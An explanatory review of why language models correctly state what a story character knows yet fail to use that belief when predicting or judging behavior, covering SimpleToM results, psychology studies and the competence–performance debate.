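# Competence and performance explanations of language models' failure to use the beliefs they infer

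## Background on inferring beliefs and using them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and other mental states to others and to reason with them. The term comes from a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Researchers now ask the same about large language models. They have found that many models correctly state what a character in a story knows, but then predict or judge the character's behavior as if the character knew everything the reader knows. Such a model may lack an ability, or it may have the ability but fail to use it. Psychologists considered the same two possibilities for children, and later for adults, and most of the terms for discussing the question come from psychology.

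### The false-belief test

The standard test of theory of mind is a short story followed by a question. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the best-known version in 1983, and *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2026) retells it. A boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is outside, his mother moves it to the green cupboard. When Maxi comes back and wants his chocolate, where will he look?

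Nearly everyone over the age of four or five picks the blue cupboard, because Maxi left the chocolate there and doesn't know that it has moved. Younger children pick the green one. Rhodes and Brandone (2014), in *Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words*, explain the error using a similar story about a girl named Sally and her marble. A child who ignores Sally's belief, but knows that she wants the marble and where it is, will predict that she goes straight to it. Children of three and under reliably make this mistake. They then answer at chance for a time, and by five they reliably answer correctly.

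The test works only if Maxi's belief is false, because otherwise a child can answer correctly without considering it. If Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate to the green cupboard, he will look for it there, and a child who thinks only about where the chocolate is will give the same answer as one who thinks about what Maxi believes. *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True Belief Control Tasks Difficult?* reports that children under four pass this true-belief version while failing the false-belief version. Their success on the true-belief version doesn't show whether they considered Maxi's belief.

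Even the false-belief version doesn't fully determine where Maxi will look first. Apperly and colleagues point out that he might know his mother always tidies food into the green cupboard, in which case he could sensibly start there. Readers rule this out because they understand how such stories work and what the questioner wants to know. A correct answer therefore draws on some understanding of storytelling as well as belief.

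Whether children take account of a false belief also depends on how they respond. Rhodes and Brandone tested 47 three-year-olds, 26 of them in a false-belief condition. An experimenter put a toy caterpillar in one of two boxes and left the room, and the child helped a second experimenter move it to the other box as a trick. A doorbell then rang, and the child had to let the first experimenter back in through one of two doors, each paired with a box. The children took account of where the experimenter would expect the toy to be when they chose a door, but not when they were asked where she thought it was. Language models show the opposite mismatch, because they report a belief correctly but fail to use it.

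### Mary and the moldy chips

The clearest demonstration of the mismatch in models comes from *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday situations. In one of them, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The text leaves out what Mary sees or thinks, so the reader has to supply the fact that nobody can see through a Pringles can. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes an older, similar test in which an experimenter shows a child an M&M box with a key inside and asks what someone who has never looked in the box would think it holds.

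Three questions follow the story. Is Mary likely to be aware that the chips are moldy? Will she pay for them or report the mold? Given that she paid, was that reasonable? Each question has two possible answers, one for each of two ways of reading the story.

| Question | Answer if Mary knows only what a shopper could know | Answer if Mary knows everything in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Is Mary aware of the mold? | No | Yes |
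| What will she do next? | Pay for the chips | Report the mold |
| Was paying reasonable? | Yes | No |

The question about awareness is a belief question, which is directly about what a character knows or believes. The other two are applied questions. They do not mention Mary's state of mind, but a reader has to use it to answer them correctly, except by luck. Researchers call the ability to answer belief questions explicit theory of mind and the ability to answer applied questions applied theory of mind.

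The quality of an applied question depends on how closely the behavior is linked to the belief, so Gu and colleagues had three human annotators review each of 3,600 stories drafted by language models. The annotators checked that the character would be unaware of the key fact, that the "unaware" action was likely if and only if the character was unaware, and that the character would take the alternative action if they somehow found out. Gu and colleagues kept a story only if all three annotators accepted every part of it.

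Each question has two options, so guessing gets about half the questions right. A model that scores well below half is therefore making a consistent mistake, as three-year-olds do with Maxi. On the applied questions, that mistake is choosing the answers in the right-hand column.

Gu and colleagues treat the judgment question as a longer inference than the behavior question. They say a reader goes from Mary's ignorance to the prediction that she will pay, and then to the verdict that paying was reasonable. The middle step may not be necessary, because the question already states that Mary paid and a reader could go directly from her ignorance to the verdict. The number of steps the question requires will matter if we explain models' failures by the length of the inference.

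### Inferring, storing and using a mental state

The psychologist Ian Apperly divides reasoning about other minds into three stages: working out what someone thinks, keeping it in memory, and using it to explain, predict or interpret what the person does. A failure at any stage can produce the same wrong answer. Wang, Ciranova and colleagues (2020) apply this scheme to healthy adults in *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* Healthy adults have little trouble with stories like Maxi's but still make surprising mistakes when they have to act on another person's point of view.

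Their experiments use the director task. The participant and a "director" stand on opposite sides of a set of shelves, and some of the slots are closed on the director's side. The director might ask the participant to move the large present when the largest one is in a closed slot. She must then mean the largest one she can see. The experimenter tells participants that the director does not know about the objects in closed slots and cannot be asking for them. In earlier studies, adults nonetheless often picked the hidden object.

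Errors on the director task probably arise when participants have to use what they have inferred about the director's view, rather than when they infer or remember it. Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017), in *Error rate on the director's task*, made the inference harder for one group, who had to work out what color an object would appear to the director through a red-tinted barrier. Another group only had to work out whether she could see the object. The harder inference did not produce more errors. The error rate was 10.0% with the tinted barriers and 16.7% with the opaque ones, compared with 3.9% for a third group that had no director and just followed a rule. The groups were small, and the red barriers may have been easier to notice, so the comparison is only suggestive. Memory is also an unlikely source of the errors, since the shelves stay in view and participants can check what the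 director sees at any moment.

Wang and colleagues then tried to improve the use stage directly. Before the task, they gave some of their 68 participants a worked example, which explained that if the director asks for the short torch, they might be tempted by the shortest one, but she can't see it, so she must mean the middle one. This greatly reduced errors but did not eliminate them. A second experiment tested parts of the example separately. Explaining how the director's view identifies the right object helped, but warning participants against relying on their own view had no significant effect. The adults could evidently draw the inference all along but often did not until prompted.

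Clinical psychologists have found a similar split between groups of people. *Explicit vs. applied theory of mind competence* (Hutchins, Prelock and colleagues, 2016) compared typically developing males with males of the same age who had autism or attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The study measured explicit theory of mind with laboratory tasks and applied theory of mind with an instrument closer to everyday life. On both measures, the typically developing group scored near the ceiling and the autistic group near the floor. The ADHD group scored high on the explicit measure and low on the applied one. The researchers concluded that children with ADHD can work out the answers to laboratory tasks but fail to apply this ability in real situations, while autistic children seem to have difficulty representing mental states at all.

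So two groups had low applied scores, apparently for different reasons, and could be distinguished only by their explicit scores. Gu and colleagues borrowed the explicit–applied terminology from this clinical work, but their applied questions are much narrower. They involve choosing between two actions for a character in a two-sentence story, not managing a conversation at school. The resemblance between a language model and a child with ADHD is only in their patterns of scores.

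### Competence and performance

These cases rest on the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made standard in the 1960s. Competence is a system's underlying capacity, and performance is what the system does on a given occasion. Other factors can raise or lower performance, so it does not always reflect competence. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) illustrates this with two students. One cheats on a test and passes without knowing the material, while the other knows the material but fails from nerves.

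A model that correctly answers "no" when asked whether Mary is aware of the mold might be like the cheating student, reaching the answer without reasoning about Mary. A model that expects her to report the mold might be like the nervous student, able to reason from her ignorance but prevented from doing so by something else. The scores alone are compatible with either explanation. Philosophers dispute whether the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all. Psychologists have mostly studied competence. Apperly and colleagues complain that research on human mindreading (their word for theory of mind in use) has concentrated on whether people possess concepts such as belief, often under the most favorable conditions for showing them, and has neglected how people manage to use those concepts on a particular occasion.

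How language models work bears on what could interfere with their performance as nerves interfere with a person's. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It calculates from all the text so far how probable each possible next token is, then adds one. Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which then becomes part of the text from which it calculates the answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write and benefit from a long chain of thought.

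A language model can reach a different answer when it writes out its steps. A model that has to answer at once must do all its work in a single pass through its network, and theoretical results show that many problems with several dependent steps can't be solved that way. Millière and Rathkopf compare such limits to those of a student who can't solve a math problem mentally but solves it immediately with pen and paper. The student doesn't learn any new mathematics by being given the paper. But a chain of thought helps only if it includes the right consideration, and a model can write several careful paragraphs about the danger of moldy food without mentioning what Mary knows.

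### The puzzle and four explanations

Several of the models that Gu and colleagues tested answered nearly every belief question correctly but got far fewer of the applied questions right on the same stories. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show what the best current systems can do, but they still raise the question of what causes the gap. A person who said that Mary doesn't know about the mold, and then expected her to report it, would seem not to have understood their own first answer.

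Researchers have proposed four explanations. The first is shallow pattern matching, where the model answers the belief question correctly using surface features of the wording or familiar story templates, without inferring a belief it could then use. The second is an omniscient default. The model can infer what Mary knows, but it tends to answer from everything stated in the text, including the mold, unless the question directs it to her point of view. The third is pragmatic misreading, where the model makes an assumption about what the asker wants and so answers a different question from the one intended, such as what a shopper should do about moldy chips. The fourth is a failure of composition. The model can infer that Mary is unaware of the mold and can predict what an unaware shopper would do, but it cannot use the first result when predicting what Mary will do.

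## How large the gap is on matched questions

All four explanations have to account for how large the gap is and where it appears. The explicit-to-applied gap is a model's accuracy on belief questions minus its accuracy on applied questions about the same stories. If the stories differed, a model might do worse on the applied questions only because their stories were harder. SimpleToM asks both kinds of questions about the same stories. Its 2026 version, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, covers 21 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.

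### The ten situations

In every story, one person lacks a fact that the reader has. Gu and colleagues chose ten everyday situations in which this happens naturally. They drew on psychological research about secrecy and deception, and on the economist George Akerlof's work on "lemons", goods whose faults a buyer can't detect before paying.

| Situation | Example of the hidden fact | Stories |
|---|---|---|
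| Food in a grocery store | A carton of milk has gone bad | 168 |
| Branded container reused for something else | A KFC bag holds yogurt | 164 |
| Opaque bag or box for personal things | A school bag holds a new toy | 142 |
| Product with a false label | The "organic" fruit is ordinary fruit | 139 |
| Healthcare product and its seller | A drug has unreported side effects | 130 |
| Service business behind the scenes | A chef hasn't cleaned the wok for days | 119 |
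| Second-hand goods | A fridge sometimes makes a loud noise | 99 |
| Misconduct that the character didn't witness | A student on another floor cheated | 87 |
| Locked device or account | Someone has forgotten a utility bill | 62 |
| Body feature under clothing | A classmate has a scar on the stomach | 37 |

The number of stories differs between situations because Gu and colleagues started with 360 drafts for each, and the annotators rejected more drafts for some situations than for others. The overall scores therefore give more weight to groceries and containers than to locked accounts. In the smallest group, which has only 37 stories, a model's measured accuracy could be off by as much as 16 points in either direction.

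Gu and colleagues kept words such as "see", "notice" and "believe" out of SimpleToM where they would reveal that the character is unaware. Some earlier datasets contain sentences like "Mei does not notice", which let a model answer a question about what Mei knows by matching on the word "notice". Leaving such words out removes that shortcut, but the correct answer to every belief question in SimpleToM is "no", so a model that always answers "no" would get them all right.

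### Accuracy on the three questions

Six of the 21 models illustrate the range of results. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Belief | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

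GPT-4o's gap is 46 points for behavior and 80 points for judgment. The margin of error on each score is under three points, so chance can't account for the gaps. People were far more consistent across the three questions on a sample of 50 stories, so the applied questions aren't especially hard for them.

Ten of the 21 models answered more than 95% of the belief questions correctly, but none of the 21 exceeded 85% on the behavior questions or 66% on the judgment questions.

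### Scores far below guessing

A model that guessed would score within about three points of 50% on this many stories. Fifteen of the 21 models scored below that range on judgment, and ten did on behavior. Llama-3.1-405B, the largest of the Meta models, got only 10.0% of the judgment questions right. An explanation of such systematic errors has to show why the model chooses the wrong answer as well as why it misses the right one.

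The gap on judgment questions could come from a simple tendency to call every action unreasonable. Every action these questions describe, such as paying for the chips, was reasonable, so a model that always answered "unreasonable" would score zero regardless of the story.

Such a habit could not produce the low behavior scores, because the two options change from story to story. GPT-3.5 chose the wrong action 92% of the time, so it must have had some way to distinguish the action that went with the hidden fact. It may have inferred what someone who knew the fact would do, or it may have chosen options such as "report the moldy chips" because they repeat more of the story's words.

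A score near 50% doesn't always mean a model is guessing. GPT-4o got 49.5% of the behavior questions right, but that figure averages high accuracy in some situations with low accuracy in others.

### Judgment compared with prediction

Sixteen of the 21 models did worse at judging whether a character's behavior was reasonable than at predicting it. In an extreme case, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus predicted the behavior correctly in 64.4% of stories but judged it correctly in only 9.6%. In more than half of the stories, it predicted an action and, in answer to a separate question, labeled that same action unreasonable.

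The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since people often do unreasonable things. But the only thing wrong with buying these chips is the mold, which Mary doesn't know about. A model that predicts she will buy them seems to have taken this into account, but it fails to do so when it then judges the purchase unreasonable.

Gu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the extra inference step they think a verdict needs. An extra step could make judgment harder, but if that were the only problem, a model's score should fall toward 50%. It wouldn't fall to 10% unless something also biased the model toward answering "not reasonable".

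The five exceptions are GPT-3.5 and four small models, which all score close to 50% on judgment. Gu and colleagues suspect that the small models are guessing, and Llama-3.1-8B's answers fit this. It got the behavior wrong and the verdict right in 33% of stories, and the behavior right and the verdict wrong in 17%. Its accuracy on each question would produce almost exactly these figures if its two answers were independent. Its 54.6% on judgment is much higher than the larger Llama model's 10.0%, but this is not evidence that it better understands what the characters know.

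### Differences between situations

Accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of story. Models predict behavior best in the stories about healthcare products, where they do nearly as well as on the belief questions. In one of these stories, a sports therapist knows that a recovery cream contains a banned substance but promotes it to an athlete to earn a commission. The correct prediction is that the athlete will buy the cream. Models usually get such predictions right, but they still tend to judge the purchase unreasonable.

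Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made models more alert in situations that involve health and drugs, but it is unclear why that would help. A model that is more alert to danger has more reason to predict that the athlete will avoid the cream, which is the wrong answer.

The way these stories introduce the hidden fact may matter more. The therapist knows about the banned substance and sells the cream anyway, which makes it obvious that one person knows something the other doesn't. In the story about Mary, nobody knows about the mold. This is also a conjecture, but an experimenter could test it by removing the therapist's knowledge from the story and asking the same questions.

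GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge behavior somewhat better, though still poorly, in the container stories, which involve an opaque bag or a reused branded box. Gu and colleagues point out that these stories resemble the classic candy-box test, so models may be matching them to similar examples in their training data.

Yet in stories about bags and boxes for personal things, GPT-4o most often makes its first mistake on the behavior question. It also fails a similar story in which Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o expects her neighbor to keep away and alert animal control, but a neighbor who saw only a heavy toolbox would offer to help carry it.

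These differences are a problem for any explanation based only on the form of the questions. The behavior and judgment questions each require the same inference from belief to action in every situation, but accuracy varies widely across situations. Something in the content of the stories must make a character's ignorance easier or harder for models to use.

### Reasoning models

Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, had the highest applied scores. In the stories about healthcare products and branded containers, o1-preview was close to perfect on all three questions.

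Other reasoning models did much worse. OpenAI's o1, released three months after o1-preview, scored more than 25 points lower than o1-preview on both applied questions, with 58.8% on behavior and 32.5% on judgment. Raising its reasoning effort added only about a point to each score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was no better at predicting behavior than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered without a chain of thought.

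o1-preview produced an average of 536 tokens for each behavior question, though the stories are only two sentences long. Gu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought lets a model go back and question its first answer. But extra effort had only a small effect on o1, which suggests that length alone isn't enough.

### Scores from 2026

*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) reported SimpleToM scores for two newer models, using 891 of SimpleToM's questions and combining behavior and judgment into one applied score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna got 87.2% of the belief questions right and 31.0% of the applied questions, a gap of 56 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 90.2% and 55.4%, a gap of 35 points. GPT-5.6-Luna's applied score is still well below what guessing would give.

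However, both are low-priced models, and Chung and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Luna at low reasoning effort and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning off. The gap persists in some models released in 2026, but these scores don't show how far it has closed in the strongest ones.

The same month, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three older open models on all of SimpleToM in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B had the most uneven scores, with 100.0% on belief, 69.6% on behavior and 3.1% on judgment. The researchers call it an open question whether the gap persists in frontier models.

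Saxena and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of each option and counted the more probable option as the model's choice. Because the models didn't write an answer, a reasoning model such as GPT-oss-20B couldn't reason before choosing.

The choice of method can change a score a great deal. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, got 23.4% of the judgment questions right in the tests by Gu and colleagues and 74.0% in those by Saxena and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B scored lower in the Saxena tests, with 26.2% compared with 54.6% in the Gu tests. Belief scores can vary as much. The same version of GPT-3.5 scored 36.5% on belief questions for Gu and colleagues and 89.6% on the subset that Chung and colleagues used.

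A difference between two papers in a single model's score therefore means little, but the gap itself is more robust. In the standard condition of all three papers, every model that got at least 80% of the belief questions right scored at least 20 points lower on the applied questions (behavior and judgment combined).

### Other paired tests

The gap is less consistent outside SimpleToM. Chung and colleagues tested Jev, a model that picks one of the options it receives and assigns a probability to each. They gave it 200 pairs of belief and behavior questions from SimpleToM and 200 from BigToM, an older collection.

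| Source of the pairs | Belief | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | 91.0 | 65.0 |
| BigToM | 84.5 | 92.0 |

The gap is reversed on BigToM. This may be partly because its stories tend to make explicit whether a character notices a change, which draws attention to what the character knows. Another possible reason is that the pairs include true-belief stories, where a model can ignore the character's belief and still answer correctly.

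Jev was often confident in its wrong answers on SimpleToM. In a separate run on nine collections, Chung and colleagues looked only at the answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 90%. Fewer than 10% of these answers were wrong on seven of the nine collections, compared with 35% on SimpleToM. This is further evidence that the errors don't come merely from uncertainty between two options.

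Saxena and colleagues found small or inconsistent gaps on two more collections. On OpenToM, the gap ranged from slightly below zero to 8.5 points. On DynToM, which follows characters through a series of scenes, it ranged from minus 7.3 to 13.7 points.

These comparisons are weaker evidence, because the questions aren't matched in the way SimpleToM's are. In an OpenToM story, Amir watches Diego move a scarf from a basket into a donation bin. The "explicit" question is about Amir's attitude to the move, and the "applied" question is about how full the basket now is from Amir's perspective. The applied question is closer to another question about what Amir believes, since it doesn't require predicting what he will do. Accuracy was also below 50% throughout on both kinds of question, and a model that fails at both will have a small gap whatever the reason for its failures.

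### A test that requires action

In all these tests, the model chooses between descriptions of what someone might do. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) had models act in a game instead. Two model-controlled agents share a virtual room with two similar boxes, one of which contains money. One agent knows which box has the money and, depending on the trial, has to guide its partner to that box or keep its partner away from it. For ten rounds the agents can move, turn and change their facial expressions, and in every third round they also talk. After the tenth round, the box nearer to the partner opens.

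In half the trials, the informed agent had instructions to consider its partner's beliefs and try to influence them. In the other half, it had instructions to act on its own preferences without doing so. The difference should be clearest when the agent and its partner are competing. An agent that ignores its partner's beliefs will head for the money and reveal the money's location, while one that considers them will try to mislead its partner.

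Yan and colleagues ran 200 trials with each of 11 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. All were open models with at most 15 billion parameters. Telling the models to consider their partner's beliefs didn't reliably change their behavior. Most gave no clear signal of where the money was. The largest InternVL model did, through its movements and gaze, but its partner didn't reliably follow.

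The comparison system PCM-LLM combines a language model with a hand-designed component that represents beliefs and connects them to actions. It succeeded in all four combinations of instruction and goal, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign that such a connection is sufficient for the task. They also trained two InternVL models to imitate PCM-LLM's moves. Both then did worse at cooperating and better at misleading, but the partners still didn't follow the signals.

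The game has no matched belief questions, so it can't show that a model understood what its partner believed and then failed to use that belief. The models may have failed before inferring any beliefs. Some barely moved their agents, and several tended to choose the same box wherever the money was. In two models that Yan and colleagues examined more closely, replacing the image with a blank one made little difference to the outcome, so these models may not have been using the image. No people played the game, so we don't know how well someone with a normal understanding of other minds would do with the same controls.

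## Whether the competence–performance distinction applies to language models

A model that describes Mary as unaware of the mold but then predicts that she will report it seems to have an ability it isn't using. This assumes that a language model can have an ability without showing it. Linguists and philosophers disagree about whether that makes sense, and those who think it does disagree about where to look for the ability.

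### From Chomsky to fair comparisons

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separated what speakers know about the grammar of their language from what they do when they speak. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that this knowledge is an idealization. Memory limits, distraction and slips of the tongue also affect actual speech. Someone who loses track of a long sentence and puts a plural verb after a singular subject still knows the rule, so Chomsky's followers treat most such errors as irrelevant to the theory of grammar.

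A theorist can blame almost any failure on performance. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn that a claim about a performance limit needs its own evidence, or it becomes an ad hoc way of rescuing a theory from the data. They add that linguists rarely supply such evidence even for people. The warning also applies to anyone who says that a model has theory of mind but that something prevented it from showing.

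The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should respect the distinction. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with a child who fails a false-belief test because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. A model's score can likewise depend on the format of the prompt or on limits on its output.

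Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison with this flaw. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

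This objection applies less to the explicit-to-applied gap, because treating people and models unequally can't produce a difference between two scores from the same model.

Chomsky described competence as a kind of knowledge, and whether language models know anything is disputed. Millière and Rathkopf avoid this dispute by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions. Performance is how closely the system's behavior meets that standard in an actual test. On this definition, the distinction applies to language models if test conditions can be less than ideal for them.

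### Katzir's case against the distinction

The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction doesn't apply. Katzir was replying to Steven Piantadosi's claim that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. As evidence, Katzir used ChatGPT's answers about which of two English sentences was better formed. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) quotes Katzir's view that models' behavior directly reflects their competence, so that when they fail, "it is their competence that is at fault".

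Hu and Levy reconstruct the reasoning. People who misread a complicated sentence can usually recover if they have enough time to reread it. A language model's probabilities for the next word depend only on its design, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the text so far. The model computes these probabilities in full every time, without getting tired or distracted. Repeating the calculation gives the same result, so extra time doesn't help. On this view, a model that fails SimpleToM's judgment questions does so because it is bad at judging behavior.

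But extra time does help a model that can use it to compute more. Chain of thought is the familiar example, though Katzir could reply that the written reasoning changes the text the model is working from and so gives it a different problem. That reply doesn't apply to an example that Millière and Rathkopf take from Jonas Geiping and colleagues, whose experimental model can repeat part of its internal calculation before it produces a word. In one test sentence, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because the blank "were too big". The model preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The weights and the text were the same throughout. Most language models can't repeat their calculations like this, but the example shows that a failure can come from too little computation.

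A predictable system can still make errors that have different sources. If one segment of a pocket calculator's display is broken, it may show a 6 whenever the answer is 8. Its circuits determine this error just as they determine a correct answer, but its arithmetic is still correct, and someone who opened it up could confirm this.

Katzir's argument does rule out loose analogies. A language model has no nerves, so anyone who compares it to a nervous student has to say what in the model corresponds to them.

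### Probabilities and prompted answers

Hu and Levy suggest that if models have a competence at all, it is most naturally found in the probabilities they assign to text, and that their answers to prompts are performance. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs. The researcher can give the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, or show it the same words and ask which word is most likely to come next. Answering the question is more demanding because the model also has to report on its own expectations.

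Hu and Levy compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions, using six models from Google and OpenAI. The tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two endings (an archer releases an arrow or an interview) and choosing the more grammatical of two sentences. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The models' answers also agreed less with those probabilities the further the task was from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge of language.

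The weakness of the proposal is that a model's answer to a question also comes from its next-word probabilities, just after different text, so Hu and Levy have compared two uses of the same mechanism. Katzir could accept all their results and say that the models are competent at continuing sentences and incompetent at answering questions about them. Millière is more sympathetic to the distinction, but he also thinks that a poor method of getting answers out of a model isn't what linguists mean by a performance limit. He sees a closer parallel where several circuits, parts of the network that each carry out a particular computation, compete to determine the model's output.

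The demands of answering a question can't explain the whole explicit-to-applied gap, because belief questions make the same demands and models answer them well. Saxena and colleagues still found the gap when they compared the probabilities models assigned to the answer options.

But that method kept the question in the prompt. A test closer to Hu and Levy's would leave it out and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Mary pays for the chips" and "Mary reports the mold" as the next sentence of the story. If the model assigned a higher probability to the sentence about paying, but answered that Mary reports the mold when asked, the problem would lie in how it handles the question.

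### Factors that can hide a competence

Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers apply the distinction unevenly. When a model passes a test, researchers ask whether it did so without the ability being tested, but when it fails, they tend to conclude that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake auxiliary oversight, because it overlooks auxiliary factors, which affect the test result but aren't part of the ability being tested. They identify three kinds of auxiliary factors in language models.

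Task demands are things a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. In one dispute over them, Taylor Webb and colleagues showed that language models could solve analogies between strings of letters about as well as people. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

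The second kind is a computational bottleneck, which limits how much processing a model can do before it answers, as in the glow-stick example. The third is mechanistic interference, where a model has learned a good method but another process disrupts it. Neel Nanda and colleagues found this in a small network they trained to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network learned a general method but kept making errors on new sums until further training removed the answers it had memorized earlier.

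Of these, interference seems the most promising explanation for Mary and the chips. A model might have one process that tracks what she knows and another that picks out the most alarming fact in the story, and the alarming fact might determine its answer. This is only a guess about the mechanism so far, and it needs the independent evidence that Millière and Buckner ask for. Millière and Rathkopf agree that the most direct way to check is to look inside the model.

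A demand counts as auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Explaining grammar is independent of following it, since many fluent speakers can't explain their own grammar. Using a belief is much less clearly independent of theory of mind, which includes reasoning with mental states as well as attributing them. A model that works out what Mary knows but can't use that inference may be competent at inferring beliefs while lacking part of theory of mind. The claim that a model "has the competence" is therefore incomplete unless the competence is specified.

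### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) focus on the use of beliefs in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They define literal theory of mind as the ability to predict what others will do, which on their account also covers inferring beliefs, intentions and emotions. Functional theory of mind is the ability to rationally adapt one's actions to others. They argue that tests for people need only measure literal theory of mind because people normally act on their predictions, whereas language models may not.

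Riemer and colleagues' main example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that plays the same move for 100 rounds. If the opponent always plays rock, the player should soon notice and play paper from then on. The researchers asked models to predict the opponent's moves, and separately had them play. They measured play by regret, which is how much less reward a player earns than it would with the best possible play. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so choosing at random gives an average regret of 1 point per round. They also calculated the regret a player would have if it always made the best reply to the model's predictions.

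| Player | Opponent's moves predicted (%) | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2-70B | 96.8 | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7 | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama-2-70B predicted nearly every move but played about as badly as a random player. The models tested are old, but their results are still relevant to how predicting relates to acting.

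Riemer and colleagues argue that random play protects against the worst possible opponent, whereas the models were facing a very easy one. They are responding to a defense that a game theorist might offer, which is that an opponent can't exploit a player who chooses each move equally often.

They also put the opponent's actual next move in the prompt. This reduced Llama-3-70B's regret per round from 0.444, when it was simply asked which move to make, to 0.238. The model still did worse than the simple program, which had to learn the game's rewards and the opponent's habits from scratch. Since the model no longer had to infer or remember anything about its opponent, the remaining errors must come from how it used the information.

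Even so, they may not show that the model was unable to choose the best reply. Its regret fell to 0.153 when the researchers added an instruction to maximize its reward, and to 0.103 when they also removed the table of rewards from the prompt. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble reasoning over so much text, which would be an auxiliary factor in Millière and Rathkopf's sense.

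On a strict functional standard, inferring a belief that never guides action doesn't count as an ability. The standard has some appeal, because people attribute beliefs to each other largely to decide what to do. But it is too easy to meet. The simple program plays very well, yet it only learns which moves earn rewards, and few people would say it understands other minds. The DeepSeek model played even better while predicting only 63.7% of the moves, so its good play can't have come from the predictions it gave when asked. Riemer and colleagues accept this consequence. They define the ability by the problem it solves and don't require any internal model of the other player.

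The functional standard also doesn't fit SimpleToM well. Predicting that Mary will pay for the chips means predicting another person's behavior, which is literal theory of mind by Riemer's definition. The explicit-to-applied gap therefore appears even though the model doesn't have to act. Models also don't always seem to ignore the beliefs they infer when predicting behavior, given how well they predict it in the healthcare stories.

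### Evidence that would show a competence

If a failure doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, other evidence has to show that the model has it. Otherwise nobody could refute the claim that it does. Three kinds of evidence are plausible, but each can mislead.

One kind of evidence for competence is success with help that doesn't supply the answer. An awareness cue tells the model to think about who is aware of what, without saying who is. If its predictions then improve, the model must have worked out the rest itself. A belief reminder provides more help, because it puts the model's own earlier answer to the belief question into the prompt. Success with a reminder shows that the model can get from a belief to a prediction, but not that it would have used the belief without the reminder. Success with worked examples is even harder to interpret because a model can learn from examples in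 its prompt, as Hu and Levy point out, and so may have acquired the ability during the test.

Any hint might also just push the model toward the less obvious option. An experimenter can check for this with stories in which Mary does see the mold. A model that reasons about her knowledge should still expect her to report the mold, while one that has merely learned to prefer the action of someone unaware of it will answer incorrectly.

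The second kind of evidence is success across formats. If a model gives the right prediction when it answers a question, continues a story and chooses a move in a game, it probably isn't relying on the wording of any one of them. This matters for belief questions because models often gave the wrong answer when Tomer Ullman made small changes to classic false-belief stories, such as making a container transparent. Failure in one format is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. A model that fails in one format and succeeds in another may have the ability, or it may have used a shortcut where it succeeded.

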